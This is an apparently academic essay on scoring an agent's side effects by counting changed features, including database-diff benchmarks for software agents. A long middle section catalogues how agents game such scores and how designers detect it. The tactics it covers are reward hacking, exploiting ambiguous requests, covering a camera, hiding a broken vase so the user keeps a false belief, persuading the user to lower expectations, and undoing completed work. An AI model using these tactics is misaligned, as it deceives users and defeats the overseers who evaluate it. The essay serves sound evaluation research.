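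The alternative is a single feature with many values. *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks* (Helmert, 2009) describes a program that finds such features automatically. (PDDL is the standard language for planning problems.) Its main example has three cars, a train and two parcels in two cities. Describing it takes 35 true-or-false features, which have about 34 billion combinations of values. But each object can be in only one place at a time, so six many-valued features are enough, and only 11,616 states can occur. A parcel's feature has eleven values, for seven places and four vehicles. *plasp 3* (2018), which describes another planning system, makes the related point that a many-valued feature makes explicit a dependency that a group of true-or-false features leaves implicit.

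A designer could also number the eleven values from 0 to 10 and store the number in binary.

| How the list stores a parcel's position | Features needed | Features changed by one move |
|---|---|---|
| One true-or-false feature for each place or vehicle | 11 | 2 |
| One feature with eleven values | 1 | 1 |
| A binary number | 4 | 1 to 4 |

In the binary version, a move from position 0 to position 8 changes one feature, while a move from 7 to 8 changes all four. The count therefore depends on the arbitrary numbering of the places.

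Leaving out some of the possible positions causes another distortion. Suppose the list has a feature for each of the seven places but none for the vehicles. A parcel delivered to the wrong address differs from the intended state in two features. A parcel that never leaves the van differs in only one, because it is missing from the right place but isn't recorded anywhere else. Counting the differences therefore ranks a robot that leaves the parcel in the van above one that delivers it to the wrong address.

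Fišer, Gnad and colleagues explain in *Custom-Design of FDR Encodings* that there may be several correct ways to group the true-or-false features. They choose the grouping that helps a particular planning method work better, which is sensible for planning but unrelated to harm. They also note that deciding whether at most one feature in a group can ever be true is as hard as planning.

How finely the state is divided can affect an outcome's score even in a tiny problem. Suppose a cup and a plate can each be on a shelf or in a robot's hand, which holds one thing at a time. The user wanted the robot to hold the cup.

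| Grouping | Robot holds the plate | Robot holds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cup is; where the plate is; whether the hand is empty | 2 | 2 |
| What the hand holds; whether the cup is on the shelf; whether the plate is on the shelf | 3 | 2 |

Both groupings describe the same states, but only the second makes holding the wrong object worse than holding nothing.

Storing each position as a single feature removes the double counting, but it treats all wrong positions alike. A parcel left next door counts the same as one sent to another country. To distinguish them, the designer would need a distance between the values, such as the distance by road.

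### Features that follow from others

Planning models often contain derived features, which depend entirely on other features. In Helmert's example, "above" is derived from "directly on top of", since one object is above another if it is directly on top of it, or directly on top of something that is above it. As *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)* (2025) explains, actions directly change only the basic features, and the planner works out the derived ones from those. It starts by treating all derived features as false, then applies the rules that define them repeatedly until no more become true.

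A score that includes derived features counts the same mistake more than once. Suppose a tower of five blocks should stand directly on a table, but a robot has left it standing on a book that was already there. Two basic features differ, because the bottom block is on the book and isn't directly on the table. Five derived features also differ, because all five blocks are now above the book. The count is 7, and for a tower of twenty blocks it would be 22, although the mistake is the same. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a test of how well language models reason about actions, includes another derived feature, whether a block is "stable". This depends on whether the block is clear and whether it is on the table, so a move that changes either of those features can also change whether the block is stable.

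The natural remedy is to count only basic features. For the tower, this gives 2 whatever its height. The designer can leave the derived features out of the score and still keep them in the model for planning, as she often should. According to *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)*, earlier work showed that removing them can make the problem or its plans grow faster than any polynomial in the worst case. Leaving them out of the score loses no information about the outcome, since the basic features determine the derived ones. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) states a similar result for databases of facts with definitions attached. If no term is defined through itself, changes in the primitive facts determine all the indirect effects on defined terms.

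But the user may care more about a derived feature than about its causes. In Herzig's circuit, the light is on when two switches are in the same position. If the score includes only the switches, flipping one adds 1 and flipping both adds 2, yet someone who wants to read would much prefer the second outcome, because the light stays on. Similarly, "the cat can get out" follows from the positions of two doors, but a designer who removed it for that reason would remove the only feature that made the weighted score correct.

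The remedy also depends on how the actions are described. If the description of turning the key lists its effects on the bolt, the latch and the indicator separately, all three are basic and unlocking the door still counts as 3 changes. If it lists only the effect on the bolt and the other two are derived, unlocking the door counts as 1.

### Temperatures and other quantities

A continuous quantity such as temperature does not divide naturally into a fixed number of features. Suppose the user wants a room at 20 °C and the list of features contains only "at least 18 °C". A fall to 18 °C goes unnoticed, while a fall to 17.9 °C counts the same as a fall to 5 °C. Recording the exact temperature is no better, because no robot will leave it unchanged to a thousandth of a degree. Every outcome would then differ from the intended state and fail the all-or-nothing measure.

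More thresholds give more grades. With a threshold at every whole degree from 16 to 20, a fall to 17.5 changes three features. With one at every half degree it changes five, and at every tenth of a degree, 25. Finer thresholds give temperature more weight relative to the vase, just as copies of the door gave the door more weight.

Thresholds work well with inclusion. A fall to 15 °C crosses every threshold that a fall to 17.5 °C crosses, and others too, so it ranks farther from the intended state. If the list instead has a feature for each band, such as "between 17 and 18 °C", moving to any other band changes two features, and inclusion can't compare any two wrong bands. Even with thresholds, inclusion can't rank a room that is too hot against one that is too cold, because the two deviations cross different thresholds.

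The designer can instead leave the quantity as a number and add a weighted difference to the score, but she then needs a scale. A fall of 5 degrees Celsius is a fall of 9 degrees Fahrenheit, so a weight of 1 per degree adds 5 to the score in one unit and 9 in the other. Dividing by the range of possible temperatures removes the unit but makes the score depend on the range. The same fall scores 0.25 if she allows for temperatures from 10 to 30 °C, and 0.1 if she allows for −10 to 40 °C.

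Equal steps may also cause unequal harm. A fall from 20 to 15 °C is a nuisance, but a fall from 4 to −1 °C can burst the pipes. A threshold at freezing point captures this difference better than a uniform scale. Forbus similarly divides a kettle's behaviour into "heating up" and "boiling" at a point where something important changes. The designer has to know where such points lie and what the features on the list mean. Klassen and colleagues mention a learned feature called "small", whose user may not know how small an object must be to count.

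### Dividing the weights or the score

Dividing a weight among parts works when the parts always change together, as with the lock. If they can change separately, it works only if their harms add up. When the vase's weight of 10 is divided equally among body, neck and handle, a broken neck scores about 3.3, hardly more than an unlocked door. But a vase with a broken neck may be as useless as one in pieces. The designer could instead assign the full 10 as soon as any part breaks. The score would then not depend on how many parts are listed, but a chipped handle would score the same as a smashed vase.

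A designer who divides weights must also decide what counts as the whole. Suppose the designer thinks the hall and the kitchen matter equally and gives each 12 points, split equally among its objects. If the hall has twelve objects and the kitchen two, an object in the hall gets 1 point and one in the kitchen gets 6. Breaking a vase would then count for much less if it had been moved from the kitchen to the hall.

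Another common adjustment is to divide the count by the number of features. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it can't change the ranking for a single list of features, because it divides every count by the same number. After the door is split, A, B and C score 3/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and the broken vase still looks best.

Dividing by the number of features is meant to make different tasks comparable, but it can distort the comparison. Many models include facts that no action can change, such as which places are connected by road. Adding 96 such facts to the four-feature house lowers the score for a broken vase from 1/4 to 1/100. The score also depends on how the state is encoded. In Helmert's transport example, an outcome with all six objects in the wrong place changes twelve of the 35 true-or-false features and scores 0.34. If the state is encoded with six many-valued features instead,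 the same outcome scores 1.

### Parikh's division into independent parts

A more principled remedy is to count independent parts of the world instead of features. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh 1999) shows that a list of features has a unique finest division into independent parts. Parikh wanted to improve belief revision. Someone who learns that she was wrong about where her children are should have no reason to reconsider her beliefs about an election in India. Parikh therefore proposes an extra postulate requiring a reasoner to revise only the part of her beliefs that the news concerns. This excludes the forgetful revision that the six basic AGM postulates allow.

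A set of beliefs splits along a division of the features into groups if the whole set follows from beliefs that are each about only one group. For example, suppose the features are *P*, *Q*, *R* and *S*, and someone believes "*P*, and either *Q* or *R*". The finest division is {*P*}, {*Q*, *R*} and {*S*}. *Q* and *R* have to share a group because a belief connects them, and *S* has its own group because the person has no beliefs about it.

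The proof relies on mixing states. A division is a splitting if we can take each group's values from a different allowed state and always get an allowed state. Suppose one splitting has groups *G*₁ and *G*₂, and another has groups *H*₁ and *H*₂. Together they cut the list into up to four overlaps. We choose any allowed state for each overlap. The first splitting lets us mix the two states chosen for the overlaps in *H*₁ into an allowed state with the chosen values throughout *H*₁. We can do the same for *H*₂. The second splitting then lets us mix these two results into an allowed state with the chosen values everywhere. The overlaps therefore form a splitting too, and it is at least as fine as the original two. Two different finest splittings can't exist, because their overlaps would be finer still.

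The result holds more widely. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) gives a shorter proof for any finite set of sentences about true-or-false features. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) states the theorem for first-order logic, which can also describe objects and relations. The paper also observes that most current logics of belief still use a single, undivided language.

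To apply the theorem to scoring, we should divide the laws that hold in every possible state, not the user's description of the state she wants. A complete description settles each feature separately, so its finest division is just the original list of features. Under the laws of the house, the bolt, latch and indicator always agree, so they form one part, and the parcel, the lamp and the vase are each a separate part. Counting the parts that contain a change gives scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the same as before the door was split. The method also removes the double counting of positions. In the transport example, the rule that each object is in exactly one place links that object's features, so the finest division of the 35 features has six parts, one for each of Helmert's many-valued features.

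Derived features can make the parts too large. The law that the cat can get out when both doors are open puts the doors and the cat into one part, so leaving one door open counts the same as leaving both open. Adding a feature "everything is in order" that depends on every other feature makes the whole house one part, and the count becomes the all-or-nothing measure. The designer therefore has to set derived features aside before dividing the rest, which has its own drawbacks.

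Useful divisions may also be hard to find. Ponomaryov (2018), in *A Polynomial Time Delta-Decomposition Algorithm for Positive DNFs*, reports that finding one is coNP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Ponomaryov also expects conditions that split at all to be rare. A fast method exists for conditions written as a list of alternatives without any "not". For example, "*x* and *a*, or *x* and *b*, or *y* and *a*, or *y* and *b*" splits into "*x* or *y*" and "*a* or *b*". Ponomaryov extends the method to parts that share some features. In a house where the lamp and the heater can be on only if the mains power is on, the three features form a single part unless parts may share the mains switch, in which case the lamp and the heater separate.

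The division also depends on the features someone started with. Parikh allows for recodings like the one that replaced "lamp on" with "match". If two children have gone to a film together, someone may naturally record whether one of them is home and whether both are in the same place. The theorem gives a unique finest division for either choice of features, but it doesn't determine which choice to use, so counting parts doesn't settle whether A or B is closer to the intended state. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) proposes a version of Parikh's postulate that doesn't depend on the choice of features, but this version constrains how people revise beliefs and doesn't provide a way to count changes.

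The theorem also doesn't help when the designer describes the vase by its body, neck and handle. These can break independently, so each counts as a part, and a smashed vase scores 3. The division is the finest for a given list, but a more detailed list can have a finer one.

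## Testing whether an agent can game the score

The faults described so far distort scores even when no one exploits them. An agent trained or selected for low scores will tend to exploit them, because training and selection favor outcomes that the measure scores too low. Gaming means lowering the score without bringing the outcome closer to what the user intended, and it doesn't require any wish to cheat. For example, a robot games the count if it breaks a vase because doing so gives a lower count.

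### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, and researchers call the general problem reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with the proxy that the agent actually receives. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π, meaning a way of behaving, earns under the two functions. The pair is hackable if the agent has two policies π and π′ with

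*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never reverses the true order. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

The same test works for scores if harm replaces the true reward. Suppose the harms in the parcel example add up, with 10 for the vase, 3 for the door and 1 for the lamp. Once the parcel has arrived, there are eight possible outcomes, which form 28 pairs. Counting reverses the true order of only one pair, B (door unlocked, lamp off) and C (vase broken), although it also ties six pairs that differ in harm. Inclusion and the all-or-nothing measure reverse none, so neither is hackable by this definition, though inclusion leaves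 nine pairs unranked and the all-or-nothing measure ties 21. A measure that gave every outcome a 0 would be unhackable too, so a useful test also checks for harm that the score doesn't penalize.

Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose one plan always leaves the lamp off, while another leaves everything as intended half the time and otherwise ends in D, with the door unlocked, the lamp off and the vase broken. The all-or-nothing measure gives the first plan a 1 and the second an average of 0.5, though their average harms are 1 and 7. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent's options include some policy and every slight variation in its action probabilities, two reward functions that both distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

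They also prove that a safe proxy with a different ranking always exists when the agent has finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition on the list of how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policies' lists must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along that line, so two rewards that vary must rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

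The same paper extends the definition to errors in the agent's predictions. A robot that wrongly expects the vase to survive a fall may end up in C even if its measure is perfect. The conditions that guarantee a proxy reward is safe do not guarantee that an imperfect model is safe. However, the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before prediction errors can reverse a comparison by more than a chosen margin.

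Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it may classify a proxy as hackable because of policies that no agent would find. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start instead from ordinary behaviour, which they call a base policy. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition the less strict of the two.

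A human courier could supply the base policy. Suppose she leaves the house in state B nine times out of ten, and in state D the tenth time because she knocks over the vase. B has a count of 2 and a harm of 4, while D has a count of 3 and a harm of 14, so count and harm correlate perfectly, and her average harm is 5. A robot that minimizes the count finds a route she never considered, which ends in state C. Its count is 1, but its harm is 10, twice her average.

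Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the agent for visiting states, and taking actions in them, more or less often than the base policy does. They measure this difference with the χ² divergence and prove that, if the penalty is large enough, any gain in the penalized proxy guarantees a gain in the true reward. In tests on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose and language models, their penalty prevented hacking better than the usual one, which compares only choices of action. The penalty is infinite for a state the courier never reaches, so the robot would never choose C. But it would also never try a harmless route that she hadn't thought of.

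### A test for each measure

A designer can test a measure by offering the robot a choice between two outcomes whose order nobody would dispute. These pairs expose a weakness in each measure:

| Measure | Less harmful outcome | More harmful outcome | Why the robot may choose the more harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Door unlocked, lamp off | Vase broken | One change instead of two |
| Inclusion | Lamp off | Door unlocked, vase broken | Neither difference set contains the other |
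| Weighted | Eleven lamps off at the main switch | Vase broken | 10 instead of 11 |
| Ranking, with "vase undamaged" at the top | Hairline crack in the vase | Every door unlocked | No change at the top level |
| All-or-nothing | Door unlocked | Door unlocked, lamp off, vase broken | 1 in both cases |

When the score counts differences, the warning sign of gaming is that the difference sets get smaller while the differences in them get worse. Weighting the differences is the natural remedy, but it creates other problems.

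When outcomes are compared by inclusion, a robot can get away with a destructive act by leaving alone some trivial thing that every harmless route changes. If every harmless route requires switching off the lamp, then an outcome with the lamp on can't be ranked as worse than the harmless ones, whatever else the robot damages. A designer can check for this by looking for robots that preserve trivial details while doing serious damage. Limiting the number of changes as well would rule out some of these outcomes, but not one where the only change is a broken vase.

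Even when each feature has the correct weight, adding up the weights can favor one grave change over many small ones, which is wrong if the small harms don't add up. Eleven lamps left off, for example, count as eleven changes, but one press of the main switch relights them all. Errors in the weights are more dangerous. Suppose a robot has to break one of a hundred vases to get through a storeroom. Ninety-nine are worth 10 each and the last is worth 1,000, but the designer has typed 1 for it. A robot that chose at random would break the valuable vase on average once in a hundred trips, while one that minimizes the score would break it every time.

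*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who classify such mistakes as misweighting. Their other two categories are ontological errors, where the proxy relies on the wrong concept, and scope errors, where it covers too small a part of the world. Robust optimization handles uncertain weights by preparing for the worst case among a set of plausible proxies. If the vase's weight could be anything from 2 to 10, the worst score for C is 10 and the score for B is 4, so the robot spares the vase. This method doesn't protect against a true weight outside the range, and a wide range makes the robot overcautious.

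A ranking gives the robot no reason to limit lesser changes when they protect the top-ranked feature. If the ranking compares risks, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a crack justifies unlocking every door. The designer can spot this flaw when the robot makes many lesser changes for a negligible gain at the top level. She can reserve that level for harms nobody would trade off against lesser changes, such as injury, and test the definition by offering the robot trivial versions of those harms. But this doesn't solve the problem of tiny risks, because the robot can still make many lesser changes to slightly reduce the chance of a serious harm.

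The all-or-nothing measure stops restraining the robot as soon as one change is unavoidable. If the number of other changes rises sharply in tasks that require at least one, the robot is probably exploiting this. The designer can fix the measure by including the unavoidable change in the reference state. She has to determine what was unavoidable when the robot started, not when it finished. Otherwise, a robot could lose the key and then leave the door unlocked without penalty.

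### Choosing a convenient reading of the request

If a request could mean several things, measuring the distance to the nearest acceptable state lets the agent pick its own interpretation. Suppose a user asks a robot to get the house "ready", meaning ready for the night, with the door locked and the lamp off. If the robot leaves the door unlocked and the lamp on, it can claim that it was preparing for a guest. It then scores 0, although two features differ from what the user meant.

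*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks, 45 of them ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails fitted the description. Although the models were told to ask when a request was ambiguous, they made a change without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, with rates from 20% for the most careful model to 62% for the least. Nobody was scoring the models while they worked, so these guesses show only an opportunity for gaming.

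*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. Stronger models exploited the ambiguity to pursue that goal, and the models that did so reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict.

To detect whether an agent chooses the reading that takes the least effort, a designer can change which reading is easier to carry out. If a robot takes "ready" to mean "for the night" only when the door is easy to lock, it is choosing by effort. A designer can counter this by making the agent confirm its reading before it acts. In a trial with three models, a confirmation rule cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but it lowered the rate at which the models achieved the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent could also avoid all blame by asking about everything,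 so *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures unnecessary questions as well. People don't always agree on which questions are necessary. Annotators judged that clarification was needed in only 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark treated as ambiguous.

### Harm outside the feature list

No measure can detect a change that the feature list doesn't represent. A robot might spare the vase by dragging its heavy stand across a wooden floor, and the scratches won't affect the score if the list has no entry for them. Merging several features into one also hides some changes among them.

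*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as compression. What people want depends on many features, but an evaluator reduces them to a score and gives the same score to very different behaviours. A flawed evaluator might, for example, reward a fabricated argument as highly as a valid proof. Training then pushes a model towards whichever high-scoring behaviour takes the least effort. Skalse and colleagues cite a related result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that optimizing a proxy that omits some of the features that matter can make the true reward arbitrarily low, under certain assumptions about diminishing returns and trade-offs.

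If the score keeps improving but the owner's complaints don't decrease, the robot may be gaming the score. The designer can check by scoring the same outcomes with a second list, written by someone else and never used in training. The check weakens once she uses the second list to choose between robots, because they are then selected for scoring well on it too. It also can't reveal a harm that is on neither list.

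### Changing what people know and believe

Lists of physical features leave out what people believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that an agent causes without its objective specifying that change. The effect may be a false belief. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, you still expect cake after dinner, but that belief is now false. The effect may also be ignorance, as when someone changes your password. It can even be a true belief that leads to harm, as when an assistant correctly tells someone that a mall is open and he goes there during a pandemic.

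Klassen and colleagues tested three robots in a simulated kitchen. The robot cooks a meal with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and may put them back in either. Then a person comes in who didn't watch the robot and can't see inside closed cupboards. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point. One robot considers only the points it loses itself. Another also considers the points the person loses, but assumes that she can see everything. The third uses a value *V*(*h*, *s*), the total reward she can expect if the kitchen is really in state *s* and she has observed only the history *h*. The table gives the points she loses because of what each robot did.

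| Situation | Robot ignores her | Robot assumes she sees everything | Robot considers what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet, and the robot can knock over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would show her food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

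The second robot was penalized for physical side effects but still knocked over the sign and left the cupboard open. The third lost 4 extra points returning everything to its original place and 2 going around the sign. But the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and a real robot would have to learn them. The method also penalizes a false belief only if it leads to a worse result for the person.

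A designer could instead add the user's beliefs to the feature list, but she should count only the false ones. If every changed belief counts, a robot that breaks the vase and tells the user scores 2, one for the vase and one for the user's new belief, while a robot that hides the pieces scores only 1. If only false beliefs count, the honest robot scores 1 and the other scores 2, because the user still believes the vase is intact.

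McIlraith (2023), in a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. A scorer can still ask the user to describe the house before she looks around, then compare her answers with a record of its actual state. This takes time, and a question about the vase may make her suspect something has happened to it.

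### Influencing the reference state and the list

If the reference state is whatever the user expects, a robot can lower its score by talking to her. Once it has persuaded her that the vase will probably break, outcome C matches her expectations and scores 0. A sign of this gaming is that the same physical outcome gets a lower score after a conversation. Recording her expectations before the robot says anything prevents this, but it also removes the credit for an honest warning. If the hatch is too small for the parcel, the robot should tell her and give her the chance to cancel the delivery. A scorer could accept a revised expectation only if she was free to refuse the change.

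An agent that asks permission can influence the list by choosing which questions to ask, for instance by asking the cat's owner about each door separately. The designer can look for permissions that are harmless individually but harmful together, and require the agent to describe the complete outcome before it acts. Long descriptions are tiring to check, so this works best for a few important combinations.

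An agent that learns its own features could make its damage disappear from the score. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that advanced systems may benefit from changing their features to make better predictions, in which case designers would lose control over how detailed the features are. If the score uses those features, training could favour ones that don't distinguish a whole vase from a broken one. To detect this, the scorer can store some old outcomes and score them again after each change. Any improvement must come from the new features, since the outcomes are the same. Scoring with a separate, fixed list of features solves the problem but misses harms that people discover later.

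Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with sensors or stored rewards as a special case of hacking. For example, a robot could cover the camera that watches the vase. Scoring every unobserved feature as changed would remove the incentive to do this, but the robot would also be penalized when a camera failed on its own.

### Undoing changes to get back to the reference state

An agent can also lower its score by reversing changes that the user wanted or that other people made. In the parcel example, a robot scored against the do-nothing state could switch the lamp back on after the resident has gone to bed.

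Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, observed trained agents doing something similar. Their grid worlds contain patterns of cells that grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and agents earn points for building or removing particular patterns. During training, some agents also received a penalty λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, excluding the agent's own cell and the goals. This is a counting measure with the initial state as its reference. For testing, Wainwright and Eckersley measured the earth mover's distance between the grid and what it would have looked like had the agent done nothing. This distance depends on how many cells would have to move to turn one pattern into the other, and how far.

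The table shows results for removal tasks in which some sources kept producing new yellow cells. Each figure is a share of the maximum possible, averaged over 100 levels that were each played ten times.

| Penalty λ per changed cell | Task completed | Damage to stable green patterns | Damage to changing yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
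| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1. With a moderate penalty, the agents destroyed the new yellow cells to bring the grid closer to its starting state, and damage rose tenfold. With the largest penalty, they hardly did the task. The penalty worked reasonably well in removal tasks without the yellow sources, where a λ of 1 reduced green damage from 0.27 to 0.19 and task completion only from 0.76 to 0.70. A designer who tested only those levels, or who used the training penalty as the test, would have missed the problem. Wainwright and Eckersley say their test measure should never be used for training, because agents would then fit themselves to it.

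The SafeLife agents reversed changes that the world had made, but an agent can also undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues produced offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earned 50 points for lifting the vase off before it reached the end and broke. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty, measured from the do-nothing state, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, while agents without any penalty scored 0.98. An undiscounted version that penalized only lost options didn't cause offsetting, because lifting the vase is reversible and so wasn't penalized.

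Krakovna and colleagues tested a countermeasure that compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the next comparison, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt, and none of the agents scored this way did so. But the comparison has to include later effects, or an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty and let it break later.

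Comparing step by step also removes the agent's reason to undo its earlier actions. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door again does not reduce the penalty. They conclude that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something that was only a means to the goal, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it reverses a consequence of the goal, such as the vase being safe. None of the baselines they review allows the first kind of offsetting while preventing the second.

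One proposal is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear point of completion, that a large enough reward could outweigh new side effects, and that the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. A designer can at least detect offsetting by recording the state of the house when the parcel arrives and again when the robot stops, and comparing the two to see what it reversed. She could prevent offsetting by switching the robot off on delivery, but then it couldn't lock the door afterwards.

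## Scoring software agents by their changes to stored data

Unlike a house, a database comes with a ready-made list of features. It stores records as rows in tables, and every row in a table has the same fields, such as an event's title, start time and room. One field, the primary key, identifies the row. Many benchmarks for software agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs) therefore judge an agent by the data it leaves behind. Their designers seldom mention minimal change, but each had to choose a reference state, a list of features and a measure.

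### Agent-Diff

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) presents 224 tasks for copies of four office services: Slack (messaging), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. Every run has its own database and starts from the same data. Only the agent changes that data, so its changes can be safely measured against the initial state, as in a STRIPS problem.

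Scoring takes five steps:

1. Take a snapshot of every table before the agent starts and another after it finishes.
2. Match the rows by primary key and sort the differences into added, deleted and modified rows.
3. Compare these with the task's assertions. Each assertion gives a type of change, a table, some conditions on the fields and the number of rows expected, for example "one deleted row in the files table, with this name".
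4. Disregard changes that affect only certain ignored fields, such as the time of the last update.
5. Fail the task if any remaining change has no assertion to explain it.

For snapshots *T*₀ and *T*₁ of a table, Pysklo and colleagues define the added rows as *T*₁ \ *T*₀, the deleted rows as *T*₀ \ *T*₁, and the modified rows as the pairs with the same key but different contents. Taken literally, the first two formulas also include every modified row, since its new version is missing from *T*₀ and its old version from *T*₁. To keep the three sets separate, the scorer must compare keys first.

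The fifth step alone is the strict whitelist test, which requires every change the agent makes to be on a permitted list. But the assertions also require those changes, so an agent passes only if it makes all of them and no others. This is the all-or-nothing measure over a chosen list of features, so after an agent's first unexplained change, further ones don't lower its score.

If an assertion requires a new event with a certain title but doesn't mention the room, the event can be in any room. Pysklo and colleagues also leave out notifications, which they consider irrelevant because the agent can't see them, though the people who receive them can. Two language models wrote most of the assertions, and human reviewers checked the tasks. The reviewers also deliberately made some requests vaguer, and 123 of the 224 have medium or high ambiguity. If an assertion fits only one reading of such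 a request, an agent that chooses another reasonable reading would fail.

Besides the pass rate, Pysklo and colleagues report a score that gives partial credit. A task contributes the number of assertions the agent satisfied, or 0 if there was any unexplained change, and the total is a percentage of all assertions. The score therefore counts unfinished work assertion by assertion but treats damage as all-or-nothing. These are the results for agents without documentation for the services:

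| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76 | 88.1 |
| Devstral 2512 | 74 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 65 | 79.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 64 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 | 68.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52 | 74.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 49.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29 | 38.0 |

All nine models are now well behind the best ones, but the table still shows how much the choice of measure matters. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same score, yet their pass rates are 15 points apart. Neither measure separates agents that left work undone from agents that damaged something.

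### Whole databases and chosen assertions

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a language model play customers of a shop and an airline while an agent dealt with their requests. The agent passes only if it has told the customer everything necessary and the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced, so an unrelated change anywhere in the database fails the task. In one task, the customer would like to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money. The agent must record the return and make no other change. When Pysklo and colleagues contrast Agent-Diff with this earlier benchmark, they wrongly say that it checks only the target state and not whether the agent modified anything unrelated.

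Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that the code for the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor, compares hashes of the two databases. A hash is a short code computed from all the data, and in practice any change to the data alters it. This measure is also all-or-nothing, because different hashes show that the databases differ but not how many fields differ.

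Comparing whole databases requires tasks with exactly one correct outcome. If a customer has no preferred payment method, for instance, two equally good conversations can leave different data. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than forty times with a language model, examined the tasks it rarely or never solved, and reworded the customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity. They concede that an identical database may not be enough, since an agent might issue a return without first getting the confirmation the shop's policy requires. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) similarly argues that a single check on the end state does not measure the efficiency or quality of the interaction.

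AppWorld is a benchmark of 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps. According to *ProST* (2025), its scoring program instead checks the final database against several handwritten assertions, all of which must hold. This scoring is also all-or-nothing, but an agent fails for an unwanted change only if an assertion covers it.

Salesforce's CRMAgentBench also scores behavior that a database snapshot doesn't record. Banerjee explains in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* that an agent succeeds only if it uses the right tools in the right order, leaves the right final state and changes nothing else. It fails if it refunds the correct invoice but also modifies another customer's record. It also fails if it uses a forbidden tool, even if the final data are correct.

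### Counting rows

Roy and Hölzel (2026), in *Copy-on-Write Scoring*, use a form of the counting measure. Their agents work inside a real application, but the database diverts everything they write into separate tables, so the original data stay intact. Someone first carries out the task correctly in the same way, to provide a reference. The scorer then sorts the changed rows into those that appear in both sessions (matched), only in the reference (missing) and only in the agent's session (extra). The structural score is

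matched / (matched + missing + extra).

A row counts as matched even if the agent wrote the wrong value in it. A separate content score averages the similarity of the fields in matched rows.

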